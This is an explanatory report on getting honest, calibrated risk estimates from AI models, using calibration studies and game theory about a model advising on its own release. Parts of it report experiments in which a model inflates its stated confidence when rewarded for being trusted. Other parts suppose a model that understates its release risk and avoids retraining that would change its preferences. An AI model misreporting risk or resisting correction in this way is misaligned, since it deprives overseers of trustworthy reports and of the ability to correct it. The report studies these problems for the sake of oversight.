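# Eliciting honest and calibrated risk estimates from AI systems

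## The question put to the model, and what a good answer is

Eliciting a risk estimate from an AI system means asking it for the probability that it will fail or cause harm. Developers, companies that deploy models and government evaluators all have reason to ask, because tests cover a small part of the situations a model will be used in, they have to make decisions before the tests are complete, and the model may contain information about itself that nobody else has. But they often cannot check the answer before they act on it, and sometimes cannot check it afterwards. In this report, the *adviser* is the informed party that gives the estimate, usually an AI model, and the *overseer* is the uninformed party that receives the estimate and decides what to do.

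This report's recurring example is a developer that has finished a model and must decide whether to release it. The model knows the probability p that its release causes a serious incident. The overseer does not know p, and wants to release only if p is at most 10%. The model may accept more risk, preferring release at any p up to 10% plus some margin b. If b is 10 percentage points, both favor release at a 5% risk and oppose it at 40%, but at 15% only the model favors it. The overseer asks for p, the model answers "8%", and the overseer must decide how much to rely on that answer.

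### Three kinds of risk question

The easiest risk to ask about is failure on the next task, because the outcome is known soon after the forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before they tried, then ran the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed. The overconfidence persisted with experience in a second experiment, which gave each model nine paid contracts in a row, chosen so that it could solve about half. Even at the ninth, every model predicted success more than half the time.

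The same fault appears on a larger scale in longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents, since superseded, worked on 100 hard software tasks and then estimated whether they had succeeded. The GPT agent estimated 73% success and achieved 35%, the Gemini agent estimated 77% and achieved 22%, and the Claude agent estimated 61% and achieved 27%. The Gemini agent's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between hard and easy tasks.

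A model's prediction of its own conduct in situations it has not yet met, such as whether it would lie under pressure or misuse a tool, is harder to check. Researchers can compare prediction with behaviour only in settings they can build, while the overseer mostly cares about settings they cannot. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared the two across nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, subject by subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (+0.04). Seeing the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, so the predictions seem to reflect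 general knowledge of AI assistants and very little about the particular model. The first-person wording also lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points when the models had only a description.

Rare or catastrophic events are the hardest to estimate. If each query independently has a probability q of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output in n queries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the problem, but a million queries in deployment will almost certainly show it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this gap by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test set. Their method depends on the test set resembling real use and including a representative sample of the highest-risk queries. *Estimating Tail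 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method, which pushes the model towards unsafe behaviour, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results to fit the original. This method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Both methods measure the model instead of asking it for an estimate, which would run into the problem of rounding. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from non-reasoning chat models were multiples of 5%. A model that answers in steps of five percentage points cannot express a risk of one in 10,000. However, the measurements concern harmful text in reply to a given query, and a serious incident involves much more than text.

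The release case belongs with the hard questions. There is one release and one outcome, so an incident after a forecast of 8% does not refute the forecast. There is also no outcome to check unless the release goes ahead. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user with the same problem. She can hand tasks to an AI agent or do them herself, and she learns whether the agent would have succeeded only when she lets it try. A forecast can also change the outcome. If the model estimates a 30% chance of an incident and the developer responds by repairing the fault, no incident follows and the forecast looks wrong, although it may have been right when the model made it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists what to reward in such cases as an open problem.

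### Honest, calibrated and informative

People use "reliable" for several largely unrelated properties. A report is *honest* if it matches what the adviser believes, even if the belief is wrong. Reports are *calibrated* if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. They are *informative* if they differ between cases that differ in risk. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single forecast of 8% cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

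Suppose ten earlier releases all went ahead, and releases 7 and 8 led to serious incidents. Before each release, three advisers, called Flat, Sharp and Low, estimated the probability that it would lead to a serious incident.

| | Releases 1–6 | Releases 7–8 | Releases 9–10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incident? | no | yes | no |
| Flat | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sharp | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Low | 0% | 10% | 10% |

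Flat always states the base rate, the share of all releases that end in an incident. Two of the ten releases did, so Flat's 20% is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because an overseer with a 10% limit would have blocked all ten releases, including the eight that did no harm. Sharp is calibrated too, since none of the releases it rated at 0% and half of those it rated at 50% ended in an incident. Using Sharp's estimates, the overseer would have released six and blocked four. Low separates the cases exactly as Sharp does but rates the dangerous ones far too low, at 10%. That is within the limit, so the overseer would have released all ten, including the two that ended in incidents.

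The Brier score puts these differences into one figure. It is the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, coded 1 for an incident and 0 for none, averaged over the N forecasts; lower is better. To split it into parts, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let n_k be the number of forecasts at level f_k, ō_k the share of those that ended in an incident, and ō the share over all forecasts. Then

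$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar o\,(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The calibration term penalizes estimates that differ from the observed frequencies. The resolution term rewards sorting cases into groups with different frequencies. The base-rate term depends only on the events, so no adviser can change it; here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

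| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Low | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.164 |

Low's penalty comes entirely from the four forecasts of 10% where the frequency was 50%: 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.064. This puts Low slightly behind Flat, even though Low's reports contain all the information in Sharp's. An overseer with a long record of Low's forecasts could read every "10%" as "50%" without losing any information, but could not correct Flat's forecasts in this way.

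Applying a fixed discount to a model's stated confidence is seldom enough, because the error varies with the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that the models it tested were mostly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 88%. But on the easiest version of one task, their stated confidence was 80.5% and they were right 92.0% of the time, so a fixed discount would have made those estimates less accurate.

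Ten forecasts is also a very small sample. If the true risk in each of releases 1 to 6 had been 10%, all six would still have passed without incident about 53% of the time, so the record hardly supports Sharp's 0%. The score also barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. If the true probability is one in 10,000 and an adviser says one in 1,000, the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds less than one millionth to the expected penalty.

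Neither table shows whether a model is honest, because the same reports get the same scores whatever the model believes. Flat may know only the base rate, or it may believe Sharp's numbers and withhold them, which would make its reports calibrated but dishonest. Low may believe 10%, or it may believe 50% and say 10%. Testing for honesty requires independent evidence of what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get this by questioning the model twice. They treat its consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, and count a lie when it contradicts that belief under pressure. This is a sensible approach to facts such as a national poverty rate. It may fail in the release case, because a model that cares about release has a stake in every question about p, however neutrally the overseer words it.

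### Three causes of a bad report

An adviser that gives Low's numbers may not know the risk, may know it but be unable to express it as a number, or may know it and misreport it. The overseer hears "10%" in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

The models' poor self-predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's results seem to come mostly from ignorance. When a model was shown its own measured record, its predictions reached a correlation of +0.19, while a separate model that read the same record reached +0.28. If models had private access to their own tendencies, we would expect the first model to do better. Their explanation is that no single run of the network represents a tendency across many situations, so the model has nothing to look up. They concede that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

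A model can contain information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, and the best evidence for this comes from its internal activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether the model's answer to a factual question would be correct. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence using expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Across two small reasoning models and four question sets, the probe's error was 5 to 38 times lower. On one set of obscure questions, the error was 0.661 for the larger model's stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in small models that state near-maximum confidence more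 than 90% of the time, and calls it a "readout failure".

One explanation is that training often rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and the model gets no reward for reporting its confidence accurately. The probe is a limited solution, because Xi and colleagues fitted theirs on 10,000 questions with known answers, and nobody has that many releases with known outcomes.

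Misreporting is hard to isolate because a deliberately false estimate looks the same as a mistaken one. To separate the two, Arghal and colleagues told a language model its true chance of success on each task and rewarded it, within the game, whenever the user delegated. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had just been told it would probably fail, which ignorance cannot explain. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the same incentive doubled its overconfidence from 0.096 to 0.192. It also halved the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers, from 0.285 to 0.139, so subtracting a constant would not have undone the damage. Because the prompt supplied the incentive, these results are evidence of how a model behaves when it has a reason to inflate its confidence, but not of whether deployed models have such a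 reason. The model was also overconfident by 0.096 without any incentive, so misreporting can act together with other causes.

### Cheap talk, bias and equilibrium

When a model answers "8%", and the overseer cannot verify the estimate before deciding, the answer is what economists call *cheap talk*. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines this as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". In verifiable disclosure, by contrast, a party can withhold information but cannot lie, as Kartik (2009) explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A model makes this kind of disclosure when it hands over test logs that the overseer can rerun.

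In this literature, *bias* means the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the one the overseer would want with the same knowledge. It does not mean prejudice or systematic error in the forecasts. In the release case, the bias is the margin b. An adviser with b = 0 has no reason to mislead, though it may still be ignorant or poor with numbers.

An *equilibrium* is a way of reporting and a way of interpreting reports such that neither party gains by changing only its own. Suppose the model reports p truthfully and the overseer believes every number. With b at 10 points and p at 15%, the model does better by saying 8%, so this is not an equilibrium. An overseer who sees the problem will take "8%" to mean something like "below 20%". A model that honestly reports 8% then can't show that its risk is lower than 15%, because a biased model at 15% would have given the same report.

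The opposite extreme from full trust is *babbling*, in which the messages carry no information and the overseer ignores them. This is always an equilibrium, because the model gains nothing by sending informative messages that will be ignored, and the overseer loses nothing by ignoring uninformative ones. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe the equilibria between these extremes, in which reports reveal only which interval contains the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible.

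A model can become biased without anyone intending it. Developers reward what they can measure, such as human approval or completed tasks, and a model can come to favour the measured thing over what its overseers wanted. Arghal and colleagues cite evidence that tuning on human feedback can produce sycophantic and manipulative behaviour. They also raise the possibility that a model ends up favouring engagement or revenue, both of which depend on people using it. Nobody knows how large b is in any actual model. AISI adds that the overseer can retrain the adviser and so change its preferences, a complication mostly absent from the economics of human experts. A model aware of this may have an incentive to avoid it, since admitting to a 15% risk could both prevent its release and lead to retraining that changes its preferences.

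## Theory: one unverifiable message from an adviser with other preferences

Crawford and Sobel's intervals become fewer as the adviser's bias grows, and beyond a certain point the overseer learns nothing from a single message. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds. In the simplest version of the game, the limits have an exact formula.

### How many intervals one message can distinguish

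Suppose the overseer chooses how widely to release a model, on a scale a from 0 (to nobody) to 1 (to everyone). Let s be the probability that the release causes no serious incident, so s = 1 − p. The adviser knows s, while the overseer considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The overseer's loss is (a − s)², so it wants a to equal s. The adviser's loss is (a − s − b)², so it wants a to equal s + b. Both favour a wider release for a safer model, but the adviser always wants it wider than the overseer does by b.

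Full honesty fails here too, because a trusted adviser would report s + b. But suppose the adviser says only "low" when s is below a cut-off c, and "high" when it is above. After "low", the overseer's best choice is the middle of the interval, c/2. After "high", it is (1 + c)/2. The adviser will follow this rule only if it is indifferent between the two messages when s is exactly c. If it preferred "high" at that point, it would also prefer "high" slightly below it, where the rule requires "low". The adviser's ideal release at the cut-off is c + b, so that ideal must lie halfway between the overseer's two choices:

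$$c+b=\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=\frac12-2b$$

With b = 0.12, the cut-off is 0.26, so the adviser says "low" when s is below 0.26, even though it wants wider releases than the overseer does. When s = 0.25, for example, the adviser would like a release of 0.37. Saying "low" gets it 0.13 and saying "high" gets it 0.63, and 0.13 is slightly closer. "High" covers such a long interval that the overseer's response to it overshoots even what the adviser wants.

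The cut-off falls as b grows and reaches zero at b = 1/4. "High" then covers every case, so the overseer chooses 0.5 whatever it hears, and babbling is the only equilibrium.

With a smaller bias, the adviser can distinguish more than two intervals, or *cells*, and the same indifference condition applies at each boundary. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture from 2025 gives an intuitive way to find their lengths. If two neighbouring cells were equally long, the boundary would lie halfway between the overseer's two choices, and the adviser at the boundary would prefer the upper one. To make it indifferent, the halfway point has to move up by b, which means moving the upper choice up by 2b. That choice is the middle of its cell, so the cell has to be 4b longer than the one below it. If the first of N cells has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to

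$$1=N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)$$

The first cell must have a positive length, so N cells are possible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). This gives 1/4 for two cells, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Solving for N gives the largest possible number of cells, where the brackets mean rounding up:

$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil -\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac2b}\,\right\rceil$$

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cells and losses for several biases as a benchmark for language models, and finds that the models reveal far more than the formula allows. The table shows two of the paper's cases and the two extremes. The last column adds the expected Brier score of an overseer who forecasts s from the message.

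| Bias b | Cell lengths, least safe first | Overseer's choices | Overseer's expected loss | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no limit on precision | s itself | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.04 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| 0.12 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.035 | 0.202 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

Precision falls quickly as the bias b grows. Even a bias of 0.001 limits the adviser to 22 cells, and one of 0.04 limits it to four. The cells are shortest at the dangerous end, so the adviser can be more precise about bad news than good news. With b = 0.04, its most favourable message covers the whole range from s = 0.51 to s = 1.

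These are upper limits. An equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of cells, down to babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties would choose the equilibrium with the most cells if they had to choose before the adviser learned s. The adviser's preference is less obvious than the overseer's. The adviser prefers more cells because the overseer's choices equal s on average in every equilibrium, so vagueness can't make releases wider on average and only adds errors in both directions. With b = 0.12, the adviser's expected loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the overseer knew s. The adviser would be better off if it could credibly commit to telling the truth, but after learning s it always has a reason to exaggerate.

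### Calibrated but coarse

An overseer who interprets the messages as the equilibrium prescribes makes calibrated forecasts, whatever the adviser's bias. With b = 0.12, the overseer takes "low" to mean a 13% chance of no incident. Across many releases with that message, s averages 13%, so about 13% of them pass without an incident. The calibration term of the Brier score is therefore zero in every row of the table, and the scores differ only because the messages separate the cases less and less well. With b = 0.12, for example, "high" covers both a release with a 30% chance of passing safely and one with a 95% chance.

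A good calibration record is weak evidence that an adviser shares the overseer's aims, because a biased adviser would also produce one if the overseer had learned to interpret its messages.

Also, the overseer's interpretation of the message is calibrated, but the adviser's stated numbers may not be. The theory doesn't determine the adviser's wording. The adviser could say "92% safe" for every s above 0.26, and an overseer who knew this would interpret the statement as 63%. Taken literally, the 92% would be badly overconfident. When a student in the MIT lecture suggested that an adviser in this equilibrium sometimes lies, the lecturer disagreed, because "high" truthfully reports which side of the cut-off the state is on. By that standard the adviser is honest, though it withholds most of what it knows.

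### Solving the release case

In the release case, the overseer can only release or block. Suppose again that the risk p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that the overseer's gain from a release is proportional to 10% − p, which is negative when the risk is above the overseer's 10% limit. The overseer's decision then depends only on the average risk. The model favours release at any risk up to t, which is 10% plus the model's bias.

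However many different numbers the model can state, it effectively has only two messages. If some answer leads to a release, the model will give it ("low") whenever p is at most t. If some answer leads to a block, the model will give it ("high") whenever p is above t. "Low" means that p is between 0 and t, so the average risk is t/2. The overseer will release after "low" only if t/2 is at most 10%, so the model's message can affect the decision only when t is at most 20%, which is a bias of at most 10 percentage points.

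If t is 15%, "low" means an average risk of 7.5%, so the overseer releases the model. One in three of the models released this way has a risk between 10% and 15%, and the overseer would have blocked it had it known. The overseer still gets three quarters of the gain it would get from knowing p exactly. If t is 30%, "low" means an average risk of 15%, so the overseer blocks the model. It blocks even a model with a true risk of 1%, because it can't tell that model from one with a risk of 25%.

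The answer "8%" from the first section therefore means only that the risk is at most t. When a model gives that answer, the average risk is 7.5% if its t is 15% and 15% if its t is 30%, and the specific figure of 8% adds no information in either case. When the model's message does influence the overseer, the model's own limit determines which releases go ahead. The model is then effectively making the decision, and the overseer chooses only whether to let it.

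A warning is easier to believe than a reassurance, because a model that favours release has no reason to exaggerate the risk. In the example the warning changes nothing, since the overseer would block anyway. But suppose earlier tests had shown that p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 18%. The average would be 9%, so the overseer would release by default. If a model with t = 15% then said "high", the overseer would know that p is between 15% and 18%, and would block. A model with t = 30% would never say "high", because p could not be above 18%.

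The release case is unusually simple because the overseer has only two options. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adviser's best equilibrium is easy to compute in such cases. In general, with many states and many options, it is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast for large cases) even to determine whether any equilibrium leaves the overseer better off than babbling.

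### An adviser that wants release whatever the risk

A model might favour release whatever the value of p. If the overseer asks such a model for a single number, it will babble, because it would always give the answer that made release most likely, and the overseer would learn nothing from that answer. In the MIT lecture's example, an employer who asks applicants how good they are has the same problem, because they all say they are good.

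Such an adviser can still be credible when it compares several risks. Suppose a release carries a cyber risk and a biological risk, each independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12%, and the developer has time to remove only one. On average, the larger risk is 8% and the smaller is 4%. The developer asks the model which is larger, removes the one the model names, and expects a remaining risk of 4% in either case. Both answers therefore make release equally likely, so the model has no reason to lie. Without an answer, the developer would have to pick one at random and would expect a remaining risk of 6%.

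The symmetry makes this example easy. If the model were more reluctant to lose its cyber abilities, it would name the biological risk too often, and the overseer would have to ask a different question, such as whether one risk is more than twice the other. The economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved in 2010 that some credible comparison exists under quite general conditions if the overseer knows the adviser's preferences. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied advisers of this type more generally, such as a broker advising an investor. According to Babichenko and colleagues, Lipnowski and Ravid found an exact formula for the most that such an adviser can gain by talking.

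The comparison helps the developer decide where to put its effort, but it doesn't show the total risk. The model would answer the same way even if both risks were at 11%. The model is also only indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so a small preference unknown to the overseer could make the answer useless.

### When lying has a cost

So far the adviser has been able to say anything without directly lowering its own payoff. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* assumes instead that lying directly lowers the adviser's payoff, and that bigger lies lower it more. The loss might come from penalties after a random audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. Training a model to be honest may create something like a dislike of lying, although nobody has measured how strong it is.

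Such costs reduce lying but don't end it. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every adviser claims to be somewhat better than it is. Overseers expect this and correct for it, so the exaggeration doesn't fool them on average. But the correction also gives the adviser a reason to keep exaggerating, because an overseer would apply it to an honest answer too and overestimate the risk. One of Kartik's examples is stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate.

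Advisers with bad news reveal it, because each makes a different inflated claim and an overseer who knows the pattern can work back to the truth, as with the forecaster Low in the first section. This fails for advisers with the best news. A model cannot claim a risk below zero, so the safest models all claim 0%. This is a problem in the release case, because the 10% limit is near that end of the scale. An overseer might easily tell a 60% risk from a 40% one, but get the same claim of 0% from models whose risks are 1%, 8% and 15%.

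When the penalty for lying is very large, nearly all models report something close to the truth, but as it approaches zero, most make extreme claims that are hard to tell apart. Later checks can therefore make today's answer more informative even if they catch only some lies, as long as the model expects the checks and cares about the penalty.

### Talking about extreme risks

The bias in these examples is the same at every level of risk. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2024) study a bias that grows as the situation becomes more extreme. Their adviser only wants the response to fit the situation. The overseer wants this too, but it also loses something by departing from its plans, and it loses more the larger the change. If the adjustment that fits the situation is θ, the overseer makes only aθ, with a between 0 and 1. The two agree when conditions are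 as expected (θ = 0) and disagree more as conditions get worse. Here the adviser wants the larger response, as a model might if it warned a developer that would lose money from a delay.

Close to the expected conditions, the adviser can be very precise. But even when θ has no upper limit, there is always a highest cut-off, and a single message covers everything beyond it. The adviser can credibly say that things are very bad, but not that they are ten times worse than that. Deimen and Szalay use the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as an example, though they do not claim that their theory fully describes the case. Experts had recommended significant changes to BP's procedures, including the use of 16 centralizers (devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the well), but BP used 6.

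They compare asking the expert (communication) with letting the expert decide (delegation). Scaling up all deviations by the same proportion lowers the overseer's payoff under both arrangements but never changes which is better. Making extreme conditions disproportionately likely hurts communication more than delegation. With a = 0.75, communication is better when the conditions are uniformly distributed, but delegation is better under a triangular distribution, which has more of its spread in the tails. If a is 1/2 or less, the overseer should keep the decision, because the expert's adjustments would lower its payoff too much.

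Delegation can also be better for the overseer than asking for advice in Crawford and Sobel's game. With b = 0.12, the overseer's loss is at most b², or 0.014, if it lets the adviser set the scale of the release, and 0.035 if it asks for advice. This does not justify letting a model decide on its own release, because in the release case with t = 30%, delegation is worse for the overseer than blocking everything. The calculation also requires the overseer to know that b is small, and a mistake about b would hurt it far more if it had given up the decision.

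### An adviser that can commit to a rule

In cheap talk, the adviser chooses its message after learning the risk. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the adviser commits to a disclosure rule before learning the risk, and the overseer knows the rule. A model with t = 30% could promise to report "low" only when p is at most 20%. A "low" report would then mean an average risk of exactly 10%, just low enough for the overseer to accept. Without commitment, the overseer could not rely on this promise, because the model would also report "low" at p = 25%.

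With the commitment, the model gets a release in 20% of cases instead of none. The overseer does only as well on average as if it had blocked every release, because the releases with risks below 10% benefit it exactly as much as those with risks between 10% and 20% hurt it. The model can choose a rule that leaves the overseer only just willing to follow it. If the overseer could choose the rule, it would set the cut-off at 10%.

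Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a limit on how much the overseer can gain when the adviser chooses the rule. The overseer has to answer n yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of n components is safe, and wants to get as many right as possible, while the adviser wants the overseer to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the overseer would get R₀ answers right on average without advice, it can get at most (n + R₀)/2 right on average with advice, which is at most 1.5 times R₀. For example, if the overseer would average seven correct answers out of ten without advice, it can average at most 8.5 with advice.

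The bound arises because, when the true answer to a question is "no", the overseer can be right only by answering "no", while the adviser prefers "yes". The adviser can always find a rule that gets it at least half of the extra "yes" answers it could possibly get, which leaves the overseer at most half of the possible improvement.

The 3/2 figure is only an upper bound, and the overseer gains nothing if the answers to the questions are statistically independent. Suppose each component has a 30% chance of being safe. Without advice, the overseer would call them all unsafe and be right 70% of the time. The adviser says "safe" about every safe component and about three in seven of the unsafe ones. It therefore says "safe" 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, just often enough for the overseer to follow the advice. When it says "unsafe", it is always right. The overseer's accuracy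 is still 30% + 40% = 70%, but it now accepts 60% of the components. The overseer can gain when the answers are dependent. Yachbes and Tardos give a case with six questions in which it does about 26% better than without advice.

An AI adviser may not be able to commit to a reporting policy in any case. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their benchmark because a language model usually answers after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. A developer could come close to commitment for one kind of case by freezing a model and observing how it reports in thousands of such cases with known answers. The developer would still have to assume that the model follows the same rule when asked about its own release.

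### What both sides have to know

All of these results assume that the overseer knows the bias. If it believes that t is 15% when t is really 30%, it will take "low" to mean an average risk of 7.5% and release, although the average risk is 15%. Its estimate is then no longer calibrated, as the equilibrium seemed to guarantee. Now suppose the overseer is unsure about the bias and thinks that t is equally likely to be 15% or 30%. The model with the higher limit says "low" twice as often, so the average risk after "low" is 12.5%, and the overseer blocks. To release after "low", it would have to be at least 80% sure beforehand that the model was the less biased one. Since b is unknown for every actual model, it is hard to see how the overseer could be that confident.

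The two parties must also share a *prior*, meaning a view of how likely each level of risk is before the model sends its message. The 20% limit on t assumed that all values of p were equally likely. Suppose instead that half of all candidate models carry a risk of 1%, a quarter carry 25% and a quarter carry 60%. A model with t = 30% says "low" in the first two cases, the average risk across those cases is 9%, and the overseer releases. Under the uniform prior, the overseer blocked the same model after the same message. With so few comparable releases on record, two well-informed people could reasonably disagree about which prior is closer to the truth.

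Finally, the parties need a common understanding of what the messages mean. With b = 0.04 there are four equilibria, with one, two, three and four cells, and the theory doesn't determine which one the parties are in. "High" means s above 0.42 in the equilibrium with two cells, while the top message means s above 0.51 in the one with four. The parties can communicate more through further rounds of conversation than through a single message, and an overseer can learn how to interpret an adviser's messages from long experience with it. A developer that asks a new model about its first release has no such experience and would have to guess what the model means by "8%".

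## Theory: longer conversations and repeated advice

A conversation can reveal more than a single message even when the overseer has no information to contribute. The overseer's replies can make the adviser unsure what will happen after it speaks, which changes what it is willing to say. The gain doesn't come from cross-examination, because the adviser in these models knows the truth and can lie consistently without penalty. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that in almost all cases of Crawford and Sobel's game, a longer exchange can make both parties better off than any single message. This holds even for some biases so large that a single message would reveal nothing.

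The examples below use the same game as before. The probability that a release causes no serious incident is s. The overseer wants a scale of s, and the adviser wants s + b, where b is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

### A lottery that neither side controls

The uncertainty has to come from a procedure that neither party can manipulate. Suppose each party picks a bit, 0 or 1, and both announce their bits simultaneously. The conversation ends if the bits match and continues if they differ. A party that picks its bit by tossing a fair coin makes the chance of a match one half, whatever the other party does. If both do so, neither can gain by choosing differently. Economists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*, and it can produce other odds too. For a 4/9 chance of ending, each party names a number from 1 to 9, they add the numbers and divide by 9, and the conversation ends on four of the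 nine possible remainders.

The announcements must be simultaneous. In an ordinary chat, whoever answers second sees the first bit and can choose the result. Sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic equivalent, would prevent this. The bits must also be unpredictable, which could be difficult for a model if its overseer can run copies of it beforehand.

### Krishna and Morgan's conversation

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, set out the conditions that one of Krishna and Morgan's conversations must satisfy. With b = 0.1, they give the following procedure:

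1. The adviser says whether s is below 0.2 ("low") or above it ("high"). At the same time, the parties hold a lottery.
2. After "low", the overseer chooses a scale of 0.1, the middle of the interval, and the lottery has no effect.
3. After "high", the conversation ends with probability 4/9, and the overseer chooses 0.6. With probability 5/9, the adviser also says whether s is below or above 0.4, and the overseer chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

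An adviser with s = 0.2 wants a scale of 0.3. If it says "low", it gets 0.1, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. If it says "high", it gets 0.3 if the conversation continues and 0.6 if it ends, which happens with probability 4/9, so its expected loss is 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04. The adviser is therefore indifferent between "low" and "high", as it must be at a cut-off.

If the conversation always continued, an adviser slightly below 0.2 would say "high" and get almost exactly what it wanted, so "low" would no longer cover everything below 0.2. If the conversation always ended, an adviser at 0.2 would strictly prefer "low", and the cut-off would move up to 0.3, as it is with a single message. Valsecchi's (2018) survey *Learning from Experts* explains that the randomness breaks the fixed link between the message and the decision, which gives an adviser that dislikes risk less reason to withhold information.

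Neither party could be trusted to decide whether to continue. The overseer would always want to hear more. An adviser with s = 0.3 would too, but one with s = 0.45 would rather stop, because it wants 0.55 and stopping would give it 0.6 instead of 0.7.

### How much the extra talk is worth

Goltsman and colleagues proved that no conversation can bring the overseer's expected squared error below b(1 − b)/3, even with a neutral mediator. With b = 0.1, this bound is 0.03, and Krishna and Morgan's conversation reaches it.

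| Arrangement, with b = 0.1 | Expected squared error | In units of 1/1200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 100 |
| Best single message | 0.0308 | 37 |
| Krishna and Morgan's conversation | 0.0300 | 36 |
| Best mediated talk | 0.0300 | 36 |
| Adviser chooses any scale up to 0.9 | 0.0087 | 10.4 |

A single message already achieves 63 of the 64 units of improvement possible with any amount of talk, and the lottery adds only the last one. With b = 0.12, the best single message is within about 0.1% of the limit.

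The last row describes a binding rule instead of advice. The overseer commits in advance to accept whatever scale the adviser chooses, up to a ceiling of 1 − b. Goltsman and colleagues show that this is the best binding rule for the overseer, even among rules that use randomness. The overseer gains far more from binding itself than from talking longer. As with all delegation, though, this depends on knowing that b is small.

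In the release case, where the overseer can only release or block, longer conversations don't help. A mediator who takes a report from the model and recommends release with some probability could achieve anything the parties can achieve by talking. Every model whose risk p is below its own limit t does best with the report that makes release most likely, so all of them would choose the same report. The average risk among the releases is then at least t/2, as with a single message, so the overseer still blocks every model with t = 30%.

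### Mediators and larger biases

A mediator in these models is a neutral party, possibly a simple program, that receives the adviser's report and passes a recommendation to the overseer. It helps by adding noise. In the scheme that Goltsman and colleagues analyze, with b = 0.1, the adviser tells the mediator whether s is below 0.04, between 0.04 and 0.32, or above 0.32. The mediator usually passes this report on unchanged, but one time in 126 it sends "below 0.04" regardless of what the adviser said.

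This rare error allows three intervals where a direct message allows only two. Without the error, the overseer would respond to "below 0.04" with a scale of 0.02, and the adviser would exaggerate to avoid that. The overseer instead chooses 0.1 because it knows that some of these messages come from much safer models. An adviser with s = 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.1 and the 0.18 it would get by sending the middle report, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The overseer's average error is again 36/1200.

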